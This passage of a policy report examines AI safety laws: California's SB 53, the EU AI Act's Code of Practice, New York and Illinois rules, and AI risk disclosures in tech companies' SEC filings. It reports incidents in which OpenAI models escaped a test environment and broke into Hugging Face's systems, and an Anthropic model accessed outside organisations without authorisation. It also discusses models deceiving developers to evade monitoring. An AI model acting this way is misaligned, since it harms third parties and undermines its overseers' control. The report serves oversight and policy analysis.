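OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation of our approach" and said the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". It had published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework and given Astra the framework's highest cyber rating, "Critical".

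These evaluations do not fully address the complaint. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of loss of control, a risk that OpenAI's own models had recently demonstrated by escaping from a test environment.

The omission is more serious if the Frontier Governance Framework is the document the statute requires, because the law then provides a penalty whether OpenAI never assigned the tiers or assigned them and kept them private. In the first case, it failed to follow the framework. In the second, it may have followed the framework but left required results out of its reports on the models.

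OpenAI's best defence is probably that the Preparedness Framework is the framework that SB 53 requires, and that the newer Frontier Governance Framework is only a guide to it. But the Frontier Governance Framework contains its own commitments, which a reader would reasonably expect OpenAI to keep. The defence would also make it harder to argue that the Preparedness Framework was not binding when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February. The Preparedness Framework appears to have been the binding one then anyway, because SB 53 had required a framework since January and OpenAI didn't publish the Frontier Governance Framework until May.

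The financial risk is small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The statute does not explain how to count violations. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if each release counted as one violation, or $12 million if a court counted each missing tier separately, which would make twelve violations. A public finding that the company had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than either penalty.

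Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, emphasises that the law requires little, because OpenAI could choose its own rules and change them as long as it followed them and was honest about them. OpenAI could have avoided this complaint by assigning and publishing the tiers, or by revising the promise and explaining why.

### Why the law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the July 2026 incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. California officials said it did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The reason lies in the four events that the law defines as critical safety incidents:

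- **Theft of or tampering with a model's weights**, the numbers that determine how it works, if this causes death or bodily injury. Hugging Face suffered a break-in, but there were no reports of physical harm.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** This would require more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- **Loss of control of a model**, if this causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI did lose control of its models, but again nobody was reported hurt.
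- **Deception of the developer by a model** to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This has no injury requirement, so it comes closest. But it excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to provoke, and breaking out of a test environment does not necessarily involve deceiving the developer.

The definitions therefore cover disasters better than near misses. An incident in which a model hacks another company without injuring anyone may be the clearest warning regulators get before something worse, but the developer can usually keep it private. The Hugging Face incident became public because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

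On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. The company wants SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models cannot get around a developer's internal controls.

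The proposed definition fits the Hugging Face case closely, and perhaps too narrowly. It would cover a break-in that injured nobody, but apparently not a model copying itself to an unauthorised server within its developer's own network. The requested improvements to internal security might reduce the danger of such copying without making it reportable.

Even a broader definition of a reportable incident might not inform the public. The developer must file a confidential report within 15 days, and the incident later appears in anonymised form in a yearly summary. If the law had covered the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI had done only what the law required, state officials would have learned of the break-in, but other AI companies and the public might not have.

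Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, said Newsom should have signed SB 1047. That bill would have imposed duties before training, so it might have applied to models under test. It is much less certain that its safety protocols would have prevented this escape.

### Who checks the claims

Outsiders can check whether a company published a risk tier, but not whether it properly ran the test behind that tier. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without a strong requirement for outside verification, officials might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. It cited the expert report that Newsom commissioned after his veto, which concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient" and used the tobacco industry as an example of companies distorting what the public knows.

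In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting laws like SB 53 into practice. It describes an arrangement in which companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies verify the companies' claims. The guide concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also calls for the state to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

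Much of the law's effect depends on how the state implements it, including how detailed it requires frameworks to be and which incident reports it examines first. Both complaints against OpenAI would have left much less to argue about if the company's framework had stated exactly when the extra safeguards applied and where it would publish its risk tiers.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a critical first step that will generate evidence for later laws. That is a reasonable argument for starting with disclosure, but the statute relies much more on trust than on verification. It gives officials confidential summaries, protects whistleblowers and punishes false statements, but it requires no independent audit and creates no government testing programme. Several of the report's contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the outcome. One writer now works for California's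 Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers (2026) reports in *New York RAISE Act* that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. New York has opened registration for large developers. California's SB 53 has no register, so outsiders must work out which companies it covers. A public list of the developers registered in New York would help.

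Developers may not publish separate documents under each new law for readers to compare. Anthropic already presents its compliance framework as part of its response to SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice. If a company uses one document for several governments, a single edit can change what each of them can enforce, and a justification written for California may serve the others too.

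Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Unlike California's law, it requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits, starting in 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. How much this adds to the public record will depend on what auditors may examine and how much of what they find becomes public. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor with access to OpenAI's internal records could check how its experts had judged the model's autonomy and whether they had understood the clause that way before the release.

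## What the EU AI Act makes public and what it keeps confidential

The European Union's AI Act makes developers document more than any US state law does, but most of the documents go to a regulator rather than the public. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of American and international rules, concludes that the EU covers more models, risks and types of harm. The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks, took effect on 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of these models, could not enforce the rules until a year later.

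The Act itself requires only one public document from every provider, a summary of the content used for training. The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, so it contains little about safety. The safety material is in other documents, which the public sees only in part or not at all.

### Who may read each document

The first three rows of the table come from the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of the main documentation rule. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the next two among the extra duties for the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. The last two come from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a set of commitments that providers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety chapter.

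| Document | Who may read it | What happens to earlier versions |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including test results | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | The provider must keep the document current; the Act has no rule on old versions |
| Information for downstream firms | Companies that build the model into their own products | As above |
| Summary of training content | Anyone | The provider may replace the old text |
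| Notification of a model with systemic risk | The Commission, which must publish a list of such models | Each notification joins the earlier ones |
| Serious-incident reports | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Follow-up reports add to the first |
| Safety framework | The AI Office in full; the public in summary, where necessary | Each update has a version number, a date and a changelog |
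| Model Report, a risk assessment of one model | As for the framework | As for the framework |

Providers of open-source models don't have to produce the first two documents unless the model has systemic risk, but they must still publish the training summary.

The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commits signatories to keeping previous versions of their technical documentation for ten years after a model goes on the market, rather than overwriting them with each update. An investigator could therefore reconstruct what a signatory had written about a model at each stage, but a member of the public could not.

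The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission may learn of a model while the provider is still training it.

The EU's rules differ most from California's on incident reports. Under the Code, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. It must later explain the root cause, including the inputs that led to the model's behaviour. The five-day category appears to fit OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in, which California did not require the company to report.

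It is hard to establish what OpenAI reported. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, an MEP who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. But according to a Euractiv headline, OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act. Both accounts could be true if the notification and the post came close together. A dated public register of incident reports would settle the matter, but the Act doesn't create one.

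### What the Code of Practice asks for

A signatory's framework under the Code must set out risk tiers, explain why the signatory chose them, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. It must also estimate when the signatory will have a model that exceeds the highest tier the signatory has reached so far. At least once a year, the signatory assesses whether the framework is still adequate and records any failures to follow it, with the reasons.

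That assessment would be very useful to anyone studying broken safety commitments, but the AI Office may have to ask for it, because the Code's rule on notifying the Office refers only to the framework and its updates.

The Model Report contains the company's argument that a model's risks are acceptable. It also describes the limits of the safeguards and how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, a signatory normally updates the report at least every six months. The AI Office usually gets the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those required by national security law.

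The changelog for each document must cover "how and why" it changed, a higher standard than most companies met in Zhu's study of their public frameworks. The Code also defines "including" as introducing a minimum list, which is how Zhu reads the word.

The duty to publish is much weaker. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards. The Code does not state who decides what is necessary, so in practice the company will decide first. It also does not explicitly require the public summary to include the changelog. A signatory could weaken a commitment, explain the change fully to the AI Office, and publish a new summary with the weaker text without mentioning the change.

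The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

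Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the legal duties underlying it are mandatory. A company that doesn't sign must use "alternative adequate means" to show the Commission that it complies, and signing does not in itself prove compliance. A signatory's framework is therefore partly a voluntary pledge and partly a filing required by law.

Whether a company signed the Code is also a poor guide to how much it tells the public. Meta refused to sign, yet it published a much longer account of its April 2026 framework revision than Microsoft or Google DeepMind did of theirs. xAI signed the safety chapter, but Zhu found no public explanation for its June 2026 revision. If that document is xAI's framework under the Code, xAI had to give the AI Office a changelog, which may contain the missing explanation.

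### What companies have published

The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that providers must use the Commission's template for the training summary. The six-page form covers the model, the sources of its data, and how the provider processed the data. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for these summaries in January 2026. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, although many major providers had released updated models since the template appeared. They did find four summaries from smaller providers, and a similar document that Microsoft had not labelled as a summary under the Act.

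They scored each document on 242 points. An answer earned 1 if it was sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if not. Important questions counted for more. Transparency covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness covers whether readers can find and understand it.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
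| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

Microsoft left whole sections out of its document. It answered the form's question about whether it used public datasets by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

These scores measure how well a provider filled in the form, which can differ from how much it disclosed. Bria did well partly because it trains only on licensed data, and the template requires little information about such data. The second evaluator checked the first one's scores instead of scoring the documents independently, so their complete agreement is weak evidence that the scores are reliable. The more important finding, that small and open projects had managed to complete the form while the largest companies had not published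 one, does not depend on the scores.

Blankvoort and colleagues saved a copy of every summary in case the provider later changed it. The summaries were hard to find because the Act provides no central place for them.

The situation had improved only somewhat by late August, when Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that many developers had given few details about their data, or none.

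The safety documents are harder to count. Several large signatories publish a framework in full, either because California requires it or because they promised to years ago. Much of what European readers can see is therefore public because of Californian law. The nearest public equivalents of Model Reports are system cards, which companies were already publishing before the Code existed. A company does not have to say that a system card is its summary under the Code, and outsiders cannot compare the card with the confidential report to see what is missing.

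The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not published its risk tiers. The Code requires OpenAI to judge each model against the acceptance criteria in its framework, which include tiers. If OpenAI did this, the AI Office should already know the results, even though the public does not.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective measures and impose fines. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for companies whose models have systemic risk. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers, and downstream firms that think a provider has given them inadequate documentation.

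Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the safety questions covered how companies prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. She did not name the companies that received them. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including developers that had not published the training form. A company that ignores a first request is sent a second, and can then be fined for not replying.

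KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of restricting, withdrawing or recalling models in extreme cases. In October, Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received information requests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting, the requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent them because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

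This suggests that the regulator's files had gaps a year after the rules took effect. Legal experts also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, probably because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But the Code commits signatories to managing risks throughout development, so OpenAI and Anthropic may have promised more than the Act requires.

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments to the Act, did not loosen these duties. The Commission's consolidated text shows no amendment to Article 53. The package did delay the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. 高 reports that those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products.

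Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems will have to register them in a public EU database. Providers register a system only if the rules classify it as high-risk, so the delay will probably leave the database with few entries until the end of 2027. Even with more entries, it would be of limited use for this report, because it covers particular applications and not the general-purpose models they are built on.

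### Whether the secrecy is justified

Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, the purpose of investigations, and public and national security. The security case for keeping some of the material confidential is compelling, because a Model Report explains where a company's safeguards fall short, and an attacker could use that explanation as a guide. The report may also contain details of the model's design and the company's plans for its successor, which would interest competitors.

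Confidentiality may also make companies more honest. Companies that sign the Code agree to write down their own failures to follow their frameworks. If the AI Office published those admissions, California's attorney general or a private plaintiff could use them against the company, and its lawyers would make sure the next assessment contained fewer of them. To reassure companies, the Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

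However, these arguments justify removing passages, not withholding whole documents. An attacker gains nothing from learning that a framework changed on 3 March, or that a company now tests its models once a year instead of twice. Competitors can already read such details in published frameworks. The argument about honesty is also weaker for a framework, which describes a company's plans, than for an account of what went wrong.

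Secrecy also means that the AI Office must find every weakened commitment by itself. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Outsiders with far fewer resources found xAI's change of legal status and OpenAI's missing tiers only because they had public documents to read.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that even with full access, the AI Office would miss some of the choices companies make. Companies decide what counts as safe, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing, but they don't have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. The Code partly does this by requiring signatories to keep track of "key decisions" about risk and show them to the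 AI Office on request. But signatories don't have to gather the records in one place until asked, and the public never sees them.

The AI Office probably has, or could obtain, the most complete series of safety documents anywhere, but its archive may be incomplete. Signatories need only give it "access", for example through a link. If that link leads to a file on the company's server, the Office will have earlier versions only if its staff saved them.

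### Whether an access request could open the record

Under Regulation 1049/2001, EU citizens and residents can ask the Commission for any document it holds, including documents from companies. Researchers elsewhere would do best to work with a colleague in the EU. The Commission has 15 working days to reply and can extend the deadline once. It normally consults the company that wrote the document. An applicant who is refused twice can go to the European Ombudsman or the EU's General Court.

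The Commission can refuse a request in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It can also refuse on public security grounds, which no public interest can override. EU courts have let it presume that whole files are confidential in merger, cartel and state aid cases, and it may well seek the same presumption for AI. The Court of Justice set a more encouraging precedent in 2020, when it upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release a clinical study report over the manufacturer's objections. In that case, however, the agency wanted to disclose the document.

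A request for an entire Model Report would therefore probably fail. Requests for less sensitive parts have a better chance, because the regulation requires the Commission to release any parts of a document that no exception covers. A researcher could ask for the dates and version numbers of every framework a company has submitted, the changelogs, or the number of incident reports received each quarter. Even a list of dates would be useful, because it would reveal any revisions the company had never publicly mentioned.

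## Risk factors in the annual reports of Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta

The annual reports (Form 10-K) of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta are on EDGAR, so anyone can look up what the three companies have told investors about AI since 2018 without making an access request. Most of it concerns harm that AI could do to the company, such as lawsuits and a damaged reputation. The reports contain few safety commitments that a company could weaken. But shareholders can sue over false statements in the reports, and the sums can be hundreds of times larger than the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53.

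### Why companies warn about nearly everything

Item 105, the SEC's rule on risk factors, used to require companies to disclose their "most significant" risks. The SEC's *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020) changed this to "material" risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. Companies must now also put generic risks at the end under their own heading, and add a summary if the discussion runs past 15 pages. According to National Law Review, the SEC expected the changes to reduce generic warnings and perhaps shorten the section. The risk factors in Alphabet's *Form 10-K* for 2025 start on page 9 and the next item starts on page 23, so they take up 15 pages at most, perhaps to avoid having to add a summary.

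Companies still list almost every risk they can think of, partly because investors can sue over a foreseeable problem that a company left out (Harvard Magazine, 2019). Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a company is also generally not liable for a prediction that turns out wrong if it included "meaningful cautionary statements" with the prediction.

Suppose Alphabet predicts that a new AI product will raise its revenue, and regulators then force it to withdraw the product. If Alphabet had warned specifically about that kind of regulatory action, a shareholder who sued over the prediction would probably lose. Alphabet invokes the 1995 Act at the start of its annual reports and refers readers to the risk factors. (The Act's protection doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares to the public.)

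So a company gains from listing a risk even if nobody who works there is worried about it.

### When a warning misleads

A warning can be false if it describes a harm as possible when the harm has already happened. The leading case concerns a flaw in Google+, a social network that Google has since closed. Google discovered the flaw, which had exposed users' private data, in early 2018. Google and Alphabet chose to conceal the discovery, according to the shareholders' complaint as summarised in Justia's *Rhode Island v. Alphabet, Inc* (2021). They continued to make generic statements about cybersecurity risk and told investors that there had been "no material changes" to Alphabet's risk factors.

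A district judge dismissed the case, but the Ninth Circuit's *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021) revived part of it on 16 June 2021. The judges had to assume the complaint's facts were true, and they held that a reasonable investor could have been misled. The warning described events as hypothetical when they had allegedly "already come to fruition", as the law firm blog Cooley PubCo (2021) put it. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle.

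Alphabet filed its annual report in February 2018, before it found the flaw, so the problem lay in the quarterly reports that followed. Jenkins (2021) points out that companies must use these reports to update their risk factors for any material changes, so repeating an old warning amounts to stating that nothing important has happened. The wording was misleading because it had not changed, so comparing versions would not have revealed the problem.

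The court did not revive the claims about some of the companies' other statements, which it regarded as vague corporate commitments or puffery. This limits shareholders' ability to sue over safety promises. A statement such as "we aim to build safe AI" is probably too vague to sue over, but a more specific one, such as "we tested this model before release", might not be.

Facebook, now Meta, lost a similar ruling in the same court. Its 2016 annual report warned that third parties might misuse its users' data. By then, according to the complaint as recounted in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), Facebook had asked the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete data harvested from tens of millions of users. The Ninth Circuit held that shareholders had adequately alleged that the warning was false, according to Justia's *Amalgamated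 Bank v. Facebook, Inc* (2023).

Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court. The US government and the SEC backed the shareholders in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents*. In November 2024 the Court dismissed the appeal without deciding the question, which left the Ninth Circuit's ruling in place. The Ninth Circuit covers California and Washington, where all three companies have their headquarters. In February 2026, nearly eight years after the scandal broke, a judge was still deciding which claims in the lawsuit could go ahead.

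After the Alphabet ruling, the law firm Morrison & Foerster advised companies to consider a disclaimer stating that listing a risk does not imply it has yet to happen. This is prudent for the company, but it means readers cannot tell whether something the filing says "could" happen already has.

Alphabet's wording became more informative when it began to acknowledge that some problems had already occurred. In its report for 2019, Alphabet wrote that its brands "may be negatively affected" by various problems and that its products "may have quality issues". In its report for 2022, it wrote that its brands "have been, and may in the future be" affected and that its products "have had" such issues. The court ruled between those two reports, and its ruling may have prompted the edits, though many companies were making similar changes.

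Alphabet never made this change to its main AI warning. In its report for 2025, it still wrote that its AI products "may give rise to" harmful content and inaccuracies. Yet in February 2024, Google had suspended its Gemini model's ability to generate pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones. A lawsuit over the word "may" would be difficult, since the incident made headlines worldwide and investors could hardly have missed it. But someone who relied only on the warning's wording would conclude that these problems had not yet occurred.

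### Alphabet's AI warnings, year by year

In Alphabet's report for 2017, the passage on new products mentions technological and legal challenges but not AI or ethics. AI and ethics both appear in the report for 2018, Alphabet's first after Google published its AI Principles and its employees protested its military work.

| Report for | Filed | Change in the wording about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | February 2018 | None yet; new products "can sometimes present new and difficult" challenges |
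| 2018 | February 2019 | Products that use AI and machine learning "can raise new or exacerbate existing ethical" and other challenges |
| 2019 | February 2020 | "Can raise" becomes "raise"; "regulatory" joins the list of challenges |
| 2022 | February 2023 | Such products also "require significant investment"; "machine learning" is gone |
| 2023 | January 2024 | AI has its own warning, with a list of risks from harmful content to cybersecurity |
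| 2024 | February 2025 | "Violation of rights of publicity" joins that list; "require significant investment" is gone from the older sentence |
| 2025 | February 2026 | "Minor protection" joins the list; the AI warning moves to the top of the industry risks; in the older sentence, "may negatively affect" becomes "could harm" |

The most meaningful change of verb came in Alphabet's report for 2019. By dropping "can", the company acknowledged that its AI products raise ethical challenges, not just that they might. It also moved the sentence from a warning about competition to one about risky investments. The sentence then changed little for some time, and the 2021 version is nearly the same.

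Alphabet added the phrase "require significant investment" to its report for 2022, which it filed about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The phrase concerns money, not safety.

Among the latest changes, Alphabet's replacement of "may negatively affect" with "could harm" was probably stylistic, although the new wording sounds more serious. Alphabet made the same substitution in its warning about brands, which had been "negatively affected" in the report for 2024 and were "harmed" in the next one. It also replaced "and/or" in several places. The addition of "minor protection" is better evidence of a real concern, because it names a new subject and Alphabet also added a reference to age-appropriate experiences for minors elsewhere in the same report.

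The AI warning omits several dangers that feature prominently in the companies' safety frameworks. Alphabet lists discrimination, defamation and privacy, but not biological weapons or a model evading human control. It also doesn't mention Google DeepMind's safety framework there, so investors who relied on the warning would not have learned that the company weakened seventeen of its commitments in September 2025.

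### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft was the first to include a separate warning about AI, telling investors in its August 2018 annual report that algorithms "may be flawed" and that datasets might contain "biased information". It also wrote that its reputation could suffer if it offered AI products that were controversial because of their effects on human rights, privacy or employment. Alphabet issued its own warning about six months later, as InsideHook noted, citing *Wired*.

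By July 2023 Microsoft had expanded its warning about AI. It named OpenAI as a partner that develops some of the AI Microsoft uses and acknowledged that AI systems might generate offensive or illegal content. It also wrote that poor development practices could cause incidents that harm "individuals, customers, or society". This is an unusually direct acknowledgement that other people could be harmed, since risk factors normally concern harm to the company.

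When Alphabet's report for 2023 appeared six months later, parts of its AI warning closely resembled Microsoft's. Both companies wrote that AI could expose them to "competitive harm, regulatory action, legal liability". Alphabet also listed "human rights, privacy, employment" in the order Microsoft had used since 2018. Lawyers borrow from one another's filings, which is not improper, so a new warning may reflect what a competitor published the previous summer rather than anything the company found in its own models.

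Meta's annual report for 2023, filed in February 2024, included a separate warning about AI. Its heading, "We may not be successful in our artificial intelligence initiatives", is about commercial failure, but the text below it covers harmful content, bias and election misinformation. By January 2025, Meta had also told investors that it could not guarantee that others would not misuse the models it lets outsiders download and run.

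That warning is more informative than most because it is specific to Meta's business. Meta cannot take back a model released this way, while Alphabet and Microsoft mostly run their best models on their own computers and can cut off a customer who misuses them. The warning does not describe what Meta does before a release to reduce the danger.

### A test case: Google's pledge on weapons

In June 2018 Google published its AI Principles, which listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. Google deleted the list in early February 2025. Steiner (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the company had "quietly removed" the promise. Google's 4 February blog post about the revised principles did not mention the deletion. Alphabet filed its annual report for 2024 on 5 February.

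Neither that report nor the previous one mentions weapons or surveillance in its AI warning or its passages about Alphabet's approach to AI. A reader could not have learned from those passages that the pledge existed or that it had been removed. The only change to the AI warning was the new phrase about rights of publicity, which cover the use of people's names and likenesses.

In the business description in its annual report for 2023, Alphabet wrote that its approach was "guided by our AI Principles" and claimed to be among the first companies to publish principles that put "safety, and avoidance of harms above business considerations". In its report for 2024, Alphabet kept the first phrase but deleted the claim, as well as a sentence about the "natural tension between being bold and being responsible".

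A reader comparing the two reports on 5 February would have seen that Alphabet no longer told investors its principles put avoiding harm ahead of business, and might then have checked the principles and found the pledge missing. The filing alone would not have been enough to show that the principles had changed. Alphabet shortened the whole passage that year and cut other material, including a paragraph on the history of language models, so the statement may have been removed as part of the same edit. The close timing makes a connection plausible, but an annual report takes weeks to draft, and nobody has shown that its writers knew the principles were about to change.

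Alphabet made another deletion in the same passages that matters at least as much. It twice described its AI models as "rigorously tested" in its report for 2023, and removed both descriptions in its report for 2024. Alphabet had written that it aimed to build safe and responsible AI with rigorously tested models, but now wrote that it would do so through infrastructure, research teams and "broad global reach", none of which makes a model safe.

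Alphabet's removal of the claim about rigorous testing from the account of its approach to AI doesn't show that Google tested its models less. In the AI warning, Alphabet still told investors that it devotes "significant resources to develop, test, and maintain" its products. But this is a weaker claim than having tested models rigorously, and a shareholder would find it harder to disprove. In the report for 2025, Alphabet still describes itself as guided by its "AI principles", now with a lowercase p, but the claim about rigorous testing has not returned.

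The annual report mentioned the principles, but they were not part of it, because Alphabet states in its 10-Ks that the contents of its websites are not incorporated into the report. Google could therefore rewrite its principles at any time without amending a filing, and the phrase "guided by our AI Principles" would still be true of almost any version.

The Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2024) published a shareholder proposal asking Alphabet's board to make its audit committee responsible for "comprehensive and complete implementation" of the AI Principles. The proposal failed. Even if it had passed, the company could still have changed the principles. Companies publish such proposals in their annual meeting documents under the rule that the SEC proposed to end in September 2026.

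### What research on annual reports has found

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Marin et al., 2025) is the first large-scale study of AI warnings in Form 10-Ks. It covers more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 companies across five years and combines quantitative analysis with a closer reading of the text. The share of companies that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in the 2024 filings.

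Many of the disclosures were generic or gave few details of the company's efforts to reduce the risk. Most of the 7,000 companies do not develop advanced AI, so the increase mainly shows how widely businesses came to see AI as something to warn investors about. We can't infer from it whether the few companies that build the most capable models became more or less careful. The team has released a web tool that extracts passages from SEC filings by keyword, which should make it easier to study those developers separately.

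In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) tested whether changes in the wording of a company's reports predict its stock returns. They used the complete history of regular quarterly and annual filings by US corporations and measured how much each company's text had changed since its earlier filings. They then built a hypothetical portfolio that bought shares in companies whose wording stayed the same and bet against those whose wording changed. In the best result among several versions of the test, the portfolio earned 1.88 percentage points a month more than the risks it took would explain, or over 22% a year.

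Changes to the reports also predicted lower profits and even bankruptcies. Edits to the risk factors were especially informative, as were those about lawsuits and the chief executive or finance chief, Cohen and colleagues reported in the 2018 working paper. Yet share prices barely reacted when companies filed the altered reports, and moved only months later, when the underlying problem appeared in the news or in the company's earnings. Investors seem not to have compared the documents. The length of the reports may be part of the reason, since by 2014 the average annual report was more than six times as long as in 1995, according to the NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?*.

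The finding about inattention probably applies to safety commitments too. If professional investors with money at stake overlooked changes in public documents, it is not surprising that nobody noticed xAI's change of legal status for fifteen months. The study also supports the idea behind comparing versions, that companies sometimes reveal a problem in an edit before they announce it.

The predictions do not extend to AI safety. Cohen and colleagues could test their method against share prices and profits, which are available for every listed company. There is no comparable measure of how safe an AI developer is, and serious incidents are too rare to provide one. Their result is also an average over thousands of companies, so it does not show that any particular edit by Alphabet signals a problem. Their method would also have counted the house-style changes of 2025 as changes.

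A company that expects a lawsuit has a legal reason to add a warning about it, so bad news tends to make the risk section longer. But a company that plans to do less safety testing has no such reason to warn investors, unless it expects the decision to cost it money. It may just delete a sentence about testing from the description of its business, as Alphabet did, and a search of the risk factors would miss that change.

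### How authorities punish exaggerated AI claims

The SEC has punished companies for false statements about AI, often called AI washing. In March 2024 it announced settlements with two investment advisers. Delphia, which paid $225,000, had said that it used its clients' data to improve its AI's investment predictions, but it had not done so. Global Predictions, which paid $175,000, had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser.

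In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold voice software for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the software eliminated the need for people to take orders, but most orders still required human help. The SEC imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and its poor finances.

Prosecutors treated one private company's founder more harshly. In April 2025 they criminally charged Albert Saniger with fraud. He had raised more than $42 million for a shopping app called Nate, telling investors that AI completed the purchases. According to prosecutors, the app's automation rate was effectively zero, and contractors in the Philippines did the work by hand.

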